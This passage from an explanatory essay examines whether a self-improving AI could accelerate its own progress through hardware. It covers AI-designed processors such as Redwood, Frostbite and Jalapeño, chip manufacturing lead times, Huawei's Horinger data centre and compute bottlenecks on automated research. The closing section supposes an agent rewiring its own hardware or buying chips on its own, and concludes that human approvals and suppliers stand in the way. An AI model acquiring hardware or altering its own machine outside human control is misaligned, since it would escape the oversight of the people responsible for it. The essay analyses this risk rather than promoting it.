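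A full simulation also revealed the slowdown, but more than three hours later. For the final design, the same test took 3.9 hours in simulation and 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the time needed to fit the design to the chip. That design did 12% more work per clock tick than the best published open processor in the comparison, but it used more than twice as many logic cells, and the test conditions differed.

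Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, has produced the most ambitious designs. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, fairly calls it "a prototype and a projection", since the speed of a manufactured version is still an estimate.

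The agents also chose the architecture for the next design, Frostbite, which came in November. People supplied 25 test programs and let the agents tune their design on ten of them. The agents' first specification ran to 141 pages, and the team deleted it after the first circuit showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that Frostbite was 6.02 times as efficient as a conventional core on the ten tuning programs and 3.83 times as efficient on the other 15. The conventional core was modest, and Frostbite cannot run existing software. Even so, the gain on unseen programs is large, and it comes from choosing the architecture, the stage of design that depends most on judgement.

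| Design | What people supplied | How far testing went | Manufactured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkor's processor | A 219-word description | Simulation | No |
| Redwood | A detailed specification | FPGA | No |
| Tokyo processor | Goals, directions and approval | Simulation and FPGA | No |
| Frostbite | Test programs | Simulation | No |

AI has helped design some manufactured chips. Itoh and Kadomoto cite ChatCPU, an earlier system whose developers reported the tape-out of a processor in 2024. The most important example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which is meant to run models, not train them. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and the chip company Broadcom helped with connectivity and other areas. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report OpenAI's claim that AI made the chip's matrix engine 10%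 smaller and another arithmetic unit 8% smaller. Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear how much more AI had contributed. Making a block that skilled engineers have already designed 10% smaller is useful, but it is far less than designing the whole chip.

### What the factory adds

OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out in November 2025. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting in mid-2024, when the company began hiring a team. Engineers had been working with physical chips for three months by late August 2026, so the first ones took about six months to make and package after tape-out. By then, a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was already in the factory. Most of the production is due near the end of 2027.

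On the longer count, going from first hiring to large-scale production takes about 40 months, 16 of them for design. If AI produced a perfect design instantly, the other 24 months would remain, and the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. A company can work on several generations at once, so new chips could still appear more often than every 24 months. But anything that can be learned only from a finished chip would arrive half a year or more after tape-out. At six months per test, Thompson's 250,000 tests would have taken 125,000 years if run one after another.

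Designers learn almost everything about a chip before tape-out, when the design is sent for manufacturing. OpenAI's simulator for Jalapeño predicts the real chip's performance to within 5%. Simulation works this well partly because digital circuits suppress the physical detail that Thompson's circuit exploited. Engineers developing a new manufacturing process can't rely on simulation in the same way. They run wafers through the process, count how many chips work, adjust the machines and try again, which is slow.

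Building more factories is slower still. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading-edge chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. The most advanced factories also need lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, supplied by thousands of other firms, and a better chip design doesn't shorten the wait for a machine.

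### Energy and designs without enough chips

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has its own chip designs and access to abundant energy, but US export controls keep it from the best manufacturing equipment and from foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is therefore a natural test of how much a developer can do with only designs and energy.

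In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used records of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has about 113,000 chips, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. About 32,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would provide the same computing power.

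The Horinger data centre in China has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. At the top of the confidence interval, the figure would be about an eighth. Horinger is probably among the largest sites in China, and it had used about 11% of all the chips of its main type that Huawei had sold. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and had the first building running in June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has now.

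The shortage extends beyond one site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is the main constraint, but more memory alone would not let Huawei catch up. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's, because each of its chips would be less powerful. Huawei's designers hope to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030.

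Huawei's position is close to that of a self-improving system with excellent designs and no factory. It is a large company that knows what it needs and has government support, yet it expects to spend years catching up. Export controls are a political obstacle, however, and a laboratory that can order chips from TSMC does not face them. Energy can also be the scarcer input elsewhere. Shan and colleagues report that electricity limits OpenAI more than money does, so it designed Jalapeño to do as much as possible per watt.

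### Whether software progress needs more chips

If new chips come slowly, a self-improving system has to rely on the ones it has, and a common argument is that its progress would then stall. AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for access. The simple growth model in which AI does all the research leaves out this constraint.

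Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let *L* be research labour, whether human or automated, and *C* the computing power available for experiments. A standard formula for research output is

*R* = (½*C*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*).

Suppose that *C* stays at 1 while *L* grows from 1.

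| Elasticity *σ* | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When *σ* is below 1, experiments limit how much even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers can raise output. When it is above 1, researchers can substitute good thinking for experiments, for instance by ruling out bad ideas in advance or getting more information from each run.

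The best-known estimates conflict. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on laboratories' computing and staff. In their basic model, the two were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter at the frontier, *σ* was about zero, meaning that one could hardly replace the other. A laboratory with ten times as many chips may be able to run no more useful experiments than before if each one has also become ten times as large. Whitfill and Wu warn that the data were limited, especially on research computing and wages. The results are also weak evidence for either view because a single assumption moves the estimate from one end of the range to the other.

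The main reply is that useful computing can grow even if the stock of chips is fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models effective computing power as the physical stock multiplied by a software factor that AI research itself increases. In the formula above, doubling both *C* and *L* doubles *R*, whatever the value of *σ*. So if better software reduces the computing needed for experiments at the same rate as the computing needed to run automated researchers, experiments never become a tighter bottleneck. The paper accepts that computing for experiments could still limit progress and leaves a full account of this to later work.

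The computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, so a laboratory can now run hundreds of tests at that scale with the computing that one used to take. It is unclear how much researchers can learn about a leading model from those tests. For example, the supervision method that Anthropic's agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. If researchers can confirm an idea only near full scale, and full scale grows to use all the chips available, efficiency gains will lead to larger experiments but not more of them. Small experiments are useful but can't fully replace large ones, so progress seems likely to slow somewhat well before it stops.

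### An agent and the machine it runs on

Once a factory has made an ordinary chip, nobody can rewire it. An agent with enough access to its own computer could change clock speeds, power limits and the way its work is divided among chips, but these settings don't alter the circuits. To change the circuits, it would have to run on an FPGA or obtain a new chip.

An FPGA would give fast feedback. The Tokyo board took under half an hour to fit and test a new design, and about 27 seconds to load and run an existing one. But its processor ran at 130 MHz, a small fraction of the speed of a current manufactured chip, and had 32 kilobytes of memory for programs, while a large language model needs many gigabytes. A leading model that moved to reconfigurable hardware would probably lose much more speed than it could regain by redesigning its circuits.

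No agent in the projects described here altered its own machine. Thompson's algorithm ran on a separate computer, and the circuit it produced could only recognise tones. Redwood runs AI models on circuits that AI designed, but the system that designed them ran elsewhere. Jalapeño comes closest to a closed loop, since OpenAI's models helped design it and one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, has run on an early sample. Between the design work and that run, people approved the design, paid for it and waited for TSMC to make the chip.

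An agent working alone would need the same services. It could conceivably buy them, as OpenAI does, but it would then depend on thousands of people at other companies for the months between tape-out and delivery, and any of those companies could refuse the order.
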